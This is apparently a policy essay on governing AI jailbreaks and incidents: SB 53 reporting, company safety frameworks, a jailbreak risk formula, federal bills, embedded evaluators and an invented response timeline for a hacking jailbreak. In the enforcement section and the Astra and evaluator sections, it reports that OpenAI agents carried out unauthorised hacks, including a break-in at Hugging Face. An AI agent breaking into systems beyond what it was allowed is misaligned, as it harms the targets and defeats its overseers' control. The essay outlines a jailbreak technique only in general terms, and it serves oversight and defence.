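Reports enter Gold Eagle through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software sorts them and passes them to CERT/CC, the university's centre for coordinated disclosure. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts doubted whether CERT/CC had enough staff. Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's jailbreak report, warned that a large store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. She also questioned why the Treasury was leading the work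 when researchers already had long relationships with CERT/CC and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

Gold Eagle could still be useful after an AI model finds a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use. The government may know which hospitals or power companies are most exposed and can tell them what to repair first. When it launched Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) said the programme had begun receiving reports, but gave no figures. It is impossible to tell whether Gold Eagle has improved on the existing system without knowing how many flaws it has helped repair, and how quickly.

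### Figures, enforcement and the federal override

California has not yet published official incident figures. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires its emergency office to send the legislature a first report on January 1, 2027, and lists no earlier filing. A low number in that report would be weak evidence of safety because the law's definition of an incident excludes so much.

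The first public dispute over compliance was about a developer's safety duties rather than a missed incident report. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised concerns about hacking. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

Later in the year, an OpenAI agent carried out an unauthorised hack that SB 53 did not cover, as Pho (2026) described in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The incident was misalignment rather than misuse, but the gap affects both because a serious break-in can fall outside the law's definition if nobody is hurt. California's attorney general announced an investigation anyway, Mission Local reported. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies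 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Federal law could override the state rules before they have been tested much. In June, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but that case would not directly settle whether states can require incident reports.

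Companies reasonably complain about having to follow several sets of rules. A developer that discovers one incident could owe a report to New York within three days, to California within 15 and to the EU on another schedule. SB 53 partly solves this by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. New York's new office can also approve federal standards as an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A federal rule could therefore replace duplicate reports without lowering the standard, but a federal law that overrode the states' rules without replacing them would remove the state reporting duties.

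### Confidential or public reports

California exempts individual incident reports from public records requests. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reasoning is convincing for a report that explains how someone got weapon instructions out of a model, especially before the developer has fixed the weakness.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that expects its report to appear in the press or in a lawsuit will probably write little more than that. If the report is confidential, the developer might also explain how the attacker avoided detection and what its own staff missed, which would help officials warn others.

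But the protection is weaker than it looks because California may pass reports to the federal government, and companies may fear another order like the one in June.

The public will learn very little. The yearly summary will not identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2025). So few companies train models of this size that the office may also have to leave out details that would identify the company. A hospital choosing between two models could learn that a serious incident had occurred but not whether either model was involved.

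Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the reports achieve anything. If a company reported the same weakness three years in a row, outsiders might never find out. The emergency office must review developers' reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to order a fix or check that the fix worked. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of reporting are unclear.

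As with jailbreak bounties, parts of a report can be made public after the problem is repaired. California could keep the full report confidential but publish the developer's name, the kind of harm, and the number of days the developer took to discover and repair the problem. Companies would have less incentive to be candid, but customers and researchers could see which developers had serious incidents and how well they handled them.

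## Commitments made in advance and proposals for a public process

The incident laws mainly require developers to report harm that has already happened. They contain little about what a developer must do when it learns of a dangerous jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In June, Anthropic and the US government had to settle that question within hours while they disagreed about the facts. A precommitment, which is a public promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met, settles part of it beforehand.

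### What makes a promise usable

A usable precommitment has five parts: a trigger that someone outside the company can observe, an action, a deadline, a named decision-maker and publication of the result. For example, a developer could promise to act whenever two graders, working separately, rate a hacking jailbreak at CJS-3 or higher. Its head of safeguards would have to block that kind of request within 48 hours, and the company would publish the date, the CJS level and the action within 30 days.

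Leaving out any part of the commitment gives the company a way to avoid acting. It can keep investigating indefinitely if there is no deadline, and everyone can assume that somebody else was responsible if no person is named. If the company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the trigger ever occurred.

In June, Anthropic promised to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" against the most severe jailbreaks once it had confirmed their severity. The promise takes effect only when Anthropic itself confirms the severity, and it set no deadline for doing so. "Preliminary mitigations" could mean anything from a small change to a classifier to a block on a whole subject. Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, also sets a very high threshold.

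In a White House agreement from December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, they are also supposed to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they keep the agreement.

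Anyone can check those dates, but the agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, so a company could meet every deadline without examining misuse by its customers.

### What the company frameworks promise

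Companies' main advance commitments are the safety frameworks they agreed at the Seoul summit to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting commitments that a competitor has already made. But the scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document could score badly.

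Most of the five parts were weak or missing. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for actions as important as pausing development. It was unclear who made final decisions or held a veto. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without change logs, outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat.

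*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a more favourable picture because it records only whether an element is present. Nine of the same twelve companies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the risk could not be mitigated. The commitment names a clear action but sets no deadline, and Meta decides whether mitigation is possible.

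The thresholds that METR quotes concern what a model can do, so test results would trigger them more readily than monitoring evidence would. Such a framework can require a company to add safeguards before release without specifying what happens if somebody breaks them a week later.

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

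Both documents describe the frameworks of 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still starts from capability levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what happens after release in more detail, with sections on sorting and investigating critical safety incidents, reporting them to outsiders, assigning responsibility and changing the framework. But if OpenAI uses "critical safety incident" as California law does, most jailbreaks fall outside those sections.

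One recent case suggests that a written trigger can affect what a company does. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In August, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might be the first to qualify. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet new security standards. But OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face a month earlier, so the company might have paused those uses even without the framework.

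California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine may discourage precise promises, because it is easier to prove that a company missed a 48-hour deadline than that it failed to act "as appropriate". A law that required all five parts would remove the advantage of being vague.

### Turning a jailbreak into a risk estimate

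A severity level can serve as a trigger, but it doesn't show how long a company may take to make a repair. A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, can show this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one for misuse.

In their method, testers first attack the safeguards and record how much effort it takes to get harmful help. The developer then estimates how many potential attackers would make that effort and how much additional harm they would do. Testing continues after release, so the estimate changes when somebody finds an easier jailbreak. If the risk is about to exceed a limit set in advance, the developer has to repair the safeguard in time or restrict access.

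A simplified version of the calculation is:

extra attacks = attackers per month × share who get through × added chance of success × months until repair

Suppose 100 people a month want a model's help with a serious attack, and getting that help raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The company has promised to restrict access if a jailbreak would otherwise cause more than 0.005 expected extra attacks, which is roughly a 1 in 200 chance of one.

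| Effort needed | Share who get through | Extra attacks per month | Longest time the jailbreak may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1% | 0.001 | 5 months |
| 10 hours | 10% | 0.01 | 15 days |
| 1 hour | 60% | 0.06 | 2.5 days |

If engineers need 30 days to fix the ten-hour jailbreak, the expected number of extra attacks is 0.01, twice the limit. The company must therefore restrict access while they work. If it limits the affected requests to verified users and this removes nine attackers in ten, the expected number falls to 0.001 and the engineers can take the full 30 days.

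The 15 days include the time before discovery. If attackers have already been using the ten-hour jailbreak for ten days when the company notices it, the engineers have only five days left. Better monitoring gives them more time by detecting the jailbreak sooner.

The least reliable inputs are the number of attackers and their chance of success, which nobody can measure directly. With ten times as many attackers, the 15 days would shrink to a day and a half. The effort a jailbreak takes is easier to measure, but it can fall suddenly, because once somebody posts a jailbreak that took an expert ten hours to find, a reader can copy it in a minute.

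Several jailbreaks can each stay under the limit and still add up to a large risk. Ten a year, each just under the limit, would together cause almost 0.05 extra attacks on average, or about a 1 in 20 chance of one, so a company should also set a limit for the whole year. Even if the inputs are rough, a company and its critics who use this calculation have to say whether they disagree about the attackers, the jailbreak or the acceptable risk.

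### Who would decide under the proposals of 2026

Three documents from 2026 describe a process in some detail. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to handle jailbreak reports together and to meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Anthropic's June commitments keep most decisions inside the company but give the government more information. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, presented on November 17 by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would place federal examiners inside AI companies, as regulators already do at banks.

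| | CNAS | Anthropic's June commitments | Kelly's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | CAISI and the NSA | Anthropic, which notifies the government of significant jailbreaks | No channel for outsiders; examiners see the safeguards directly |
| Who grades | CAISI and the NSA | Anthropic, on a scale drafted with partners | Agencies set hazard levels for models, not for single jailbreaks |
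| Who decides | The government, with no office named | Anthropic | Not specified for a model already released |
| On what evidence | Reproducing the attack and its variants, and testing other models | The company's investigation; officials can test the new safeguards | Full access to facilities and models |
| Appeal | None described | None described | None described |
| What becomes public | What the process clears for disclosure | Threat reports, which officials see first | The hazard levels, within six months |

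CNAS's proposal fits the June dispute best, because officials would have had to reproduce Amazon's technique and try it on other models before choosing a response. Under Anthropic's commitments, the company would still have judged its own model. Kelly's examiners could have run the comparison on the first day, since they would already have had full access. But his framework focuses on safeguards during model development and leaves open who would handle a jailbreak found three days after release.

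Kelly also proposes penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks. These appear in the part of his plan on military and intelligence uses of AI, so it is unclear whether they would cover a developer that concealed a jailbreak of its public chatbot.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework in June. According to its sequel, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the first stage should establish common rules on transparency and accountability and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. The second stage would require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control.

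Including the hosts matters for open-weight models. If the hosts also had to watch for misuse, their monitoring would cover people who run Kimi or GLM on a rented service, but not those who run them on their own machines.

Other proposals address who may stop a model. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined stronger rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies.

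*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Evaluators, who would need no licence |
| Amodei's outline | The government, which could block risky training | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies |
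| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

A court would have been a useful check in June, because a judge would probably have asked the government for written evidence. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet for a jailbreak that nobody has yet used, and the government might not meet it until an attack was under way. A short emergency order that a court reviews within days would allow a faster response and still keep a check on officials.

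A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act covers whether a model is safe enough at release. Amazon's researchers found their technique later, so a licensing law would also need rules for the period after a model is released. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The White House already has a framework for evaluating models, but it is not public. Officials showed it to the major AI companies at a closed meeting on August 4. According to the Center for AI Safety, the framework provides for voluntary review before release, as the June executive order does. The administration was also planning to include open-weight models once they reached the frontier.

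Both Democrats and conservatives have objected to the secrecy. Democratic senators asked for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a request under freedom of information law. It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But outsiders can't check whether officials treat two companies alike unless they know who decides and on what grounds.

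The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on safety claims and a power to stop a model.

### What evaluators inside companies could check

Most of these proposals depend on outsiders seeing records that companies keep private. Two companies have begun to allow this voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

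Evaluators with that kind of access could supply several figures missing from public reports. They could compare the list of products with the list of classifiers to find traffic that nobody checks, such as the 133 million contractor chats at Anthropic. They could draw 200 closed cases at random and measure the time from the first flag to the ban, and plant test accounts to estimate how much abuse the company misses.

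Evaluators can't tell from company records how much harm a banned user did elsewhere. Users' privacy is another constraint, because checking whether investigators judged a case correctly may mean reading someone's conversations. Evaluators could often work from summaries and open the full text only for a small sample, with each access recorded in the same log used for the company's own reviewers.

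Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope. If that scope does not include misuse records, the assessor may spend all their time on how models behave on their own.

The companies also keep some control over publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

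An earlier investigation shows how to make redactions less of a problem. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in August examining the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers therefore know whether the investigators thought the missing text mattered, even though they can't see it.

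Voluntary access still depends on the developer's goodwill, so an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may worry about not being invited back. This is an argument for giving examiners a legal right of access, as under Kelly's plan or the SAFE AI Act.

### Lessons from medicines and aircraft

Drug regulators also have to find rare harms with incomplete data. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Regulators partly compensate for this by dividing the share of one drug's reports that mention a certain reaction by the same share for all other drugs.

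The same calculation could work for misuse reports. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about one model involve fake invoices (3 per cent), compared with 100 of 20,000 reports about other models (0.5 per cent). The ratio is 6, which would justify a closer look even if nobody knows how many people use each model.

The method transfers badly in one respect. Criminals hide what they do, which patients with a rash have no reason to do, and can move to another model when investigators start looking. A high ratio may also mean only that one company searches harder for fake invoices. Drug regulators treat such ratios as leads for a similar reason, because a news story about a side effect can produce a wave of reports.

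US aviation has a system for learning about mistakes that people would rather hide. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

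An AI version could protect a company that promptly reports its own monitoring failure, such as a classifier that skipped a language for a month. This would address the fear that reporting a weakness might get a product withdrawn. But removing names works in aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only half a dozen frontier developers, a few technical details would identify the company. A full account of a monitoring failure could also teach attackers how to repeat it, a danger that doesn't arise when pilots read about each other's errors.

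### One jailbreak report, day by day

An invented case shows how these pieces could work together. A researcher discovers that a model called Heron gives hacking help it should refuse if she disguises her requests as questions from an old exam. She found the trick in about ten hours, and it works six times in ten.

On day 0, she sends the details to an independent clearinghouse, which forwards them to Heron's developer and to CAISI the same afternoon. All deadlines run from this moment, so the developer can't gain time by being slow to confirm the report.

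On day 1, the developer and CAISI separately reproduce the jailbreak, try variations and give the same tasks to weaker models. The developer grades the jailbreak CJS-2 and CAISI grades it CJS-3. Under the rules, the higher grade applies until a third reviewer has graded it. Meanwhile, investigators search stored conversations and find four accounts that have used the jailbreak, the first six days earlier. The developer bans two accounts that were probing a hospital's network and limits the other two while it checks who owns them.

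On day 2, the third evaluator agrees with CAISI. The developer has promised to block a CJS-3 jailbreak within 48 hours of the report and to fix the weakness within 14 days. Its head of safeguards, who is named in the promise, sends all requests of the affected kind to a weaker model. Users see a dated notice that the safeguard on that subject is now stricter. The clearinghouse warns two other companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

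On day 4 the developer appeals. It argues that ordinary scanners can find the same flaws, so the capability gain should be zero. Three experts with no ties to the company have four days to decide, and the block stays in place until then.

On day 6, somebody posts the trick on a forum, along with a variation that gets past the new block. The effort needed drops from ten hours to minutes, and the developer's risk estimate crosses its limit. The developer then takes the next step it promised and, within 12 hours, restricts hacking-related use of Heron to verified security staff. Everyone else can still use the model for other work.

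On day 8 the experts reject the appeal because Heron found two flaws that the scanners missed. They publish a one-paragraph explanation without naming the flaws.

By day 10 the engineers have retrained the classifier, and outside testers spend two days attacking it. It stops 98 per cent of the original requests, but reworded requests still get through one time in five, so the restriction remains. A second version of the classifier passes testing, and on day 14 the developer restores access for everyone and announces that the classifier now flags more harmless requests.

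The next step would have been to withdraw Heron if the verified-user limit had also failed, or if the stored records had shown that attackers were shutting down hospitals faster than investigators could ban them. A named official could then have ordered the model offline for 72 hours. To extend the order, the official would have had to put the evidence in writing and let the developer answer it before a judge.

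On day 30 the developer publishes the dates, all three grades, the number of accounts involved and the effect on harmless requests. On day 60 the researcher may describe her method in general terms.

The number of days and the percentages are guesses, and a real case would be messier. The response to a biological jailbreak would also need to start much further up the scale, with a block on the whole subject on day 0. The developer can already apply most of the smaller steps. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's cybersecurity plan requires the company to be able to block more strictly, lower an account's usage limit, make users log in again, move them to a lower access tier or remove them.

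### Where such a process could go wrong

Fixed triggers can force the wrong response. For example, a jailbreak might reach CJS-3 on the day a free model with the same abilities appears, when blocking honest users would achieve little. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. A company could make the promised action the default and let the named decision-maker depart from it if they sign and publish a reason within a few days.

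Companies could also game the triggers. Heron's developer had a reason to prefer CJS-2, and a less honest developer could avoid finding problems by testing less. Adding another grader helps with the first problem, and using accounts that imitate abusers helps with the second. Competitors might submit exaggerated reports to get a rival's model restricted, which is a good reason to base the grade on what testers can reproduce, regardless of who sent the report.

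Every organisation that receives a working jailbreak could leak it, and most don't need it. Only the people who reproduce the jailbreak and fix the weakness it exploits need the prompt. A hospital regulator, for example, needs to know the kind of attack and its severity. The NSA's role in CNAS's plan is also a concern, because the agency breaks into foreign networks and might want some techniques to stay secret and usable. CAISI has no such mission, so it would be the better choice to lead.

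An administration could use a jailbreak as a pretext against a company it dislikes. The Center for AI Safety points out that the government has already tried more than once to restrict frontier models case by case, first by labelling one a supply chain risk and then through export controls. Orders that expire, written evidence and a public record of how officials treated similar jailbreaks at other companies would make such a pretext harder to use, though a determined government could still use its other legal powers.

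Large companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The plan's critics have a point, since a company with 30 employees can't afford the embedded evaluators and staff to answer jailbreak reports at night that Anthropic can. Tying the duties to what a model can do would spare small companies whose models are no more dangerous than existing tools. Small companies that do reach the frontier could share a publicly funded team of testers.

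However, a small developer can't be fully exempt, because its size doesn't matter to attackers. If it publishes its model's weights, the grading and the decision also have to come before the release.
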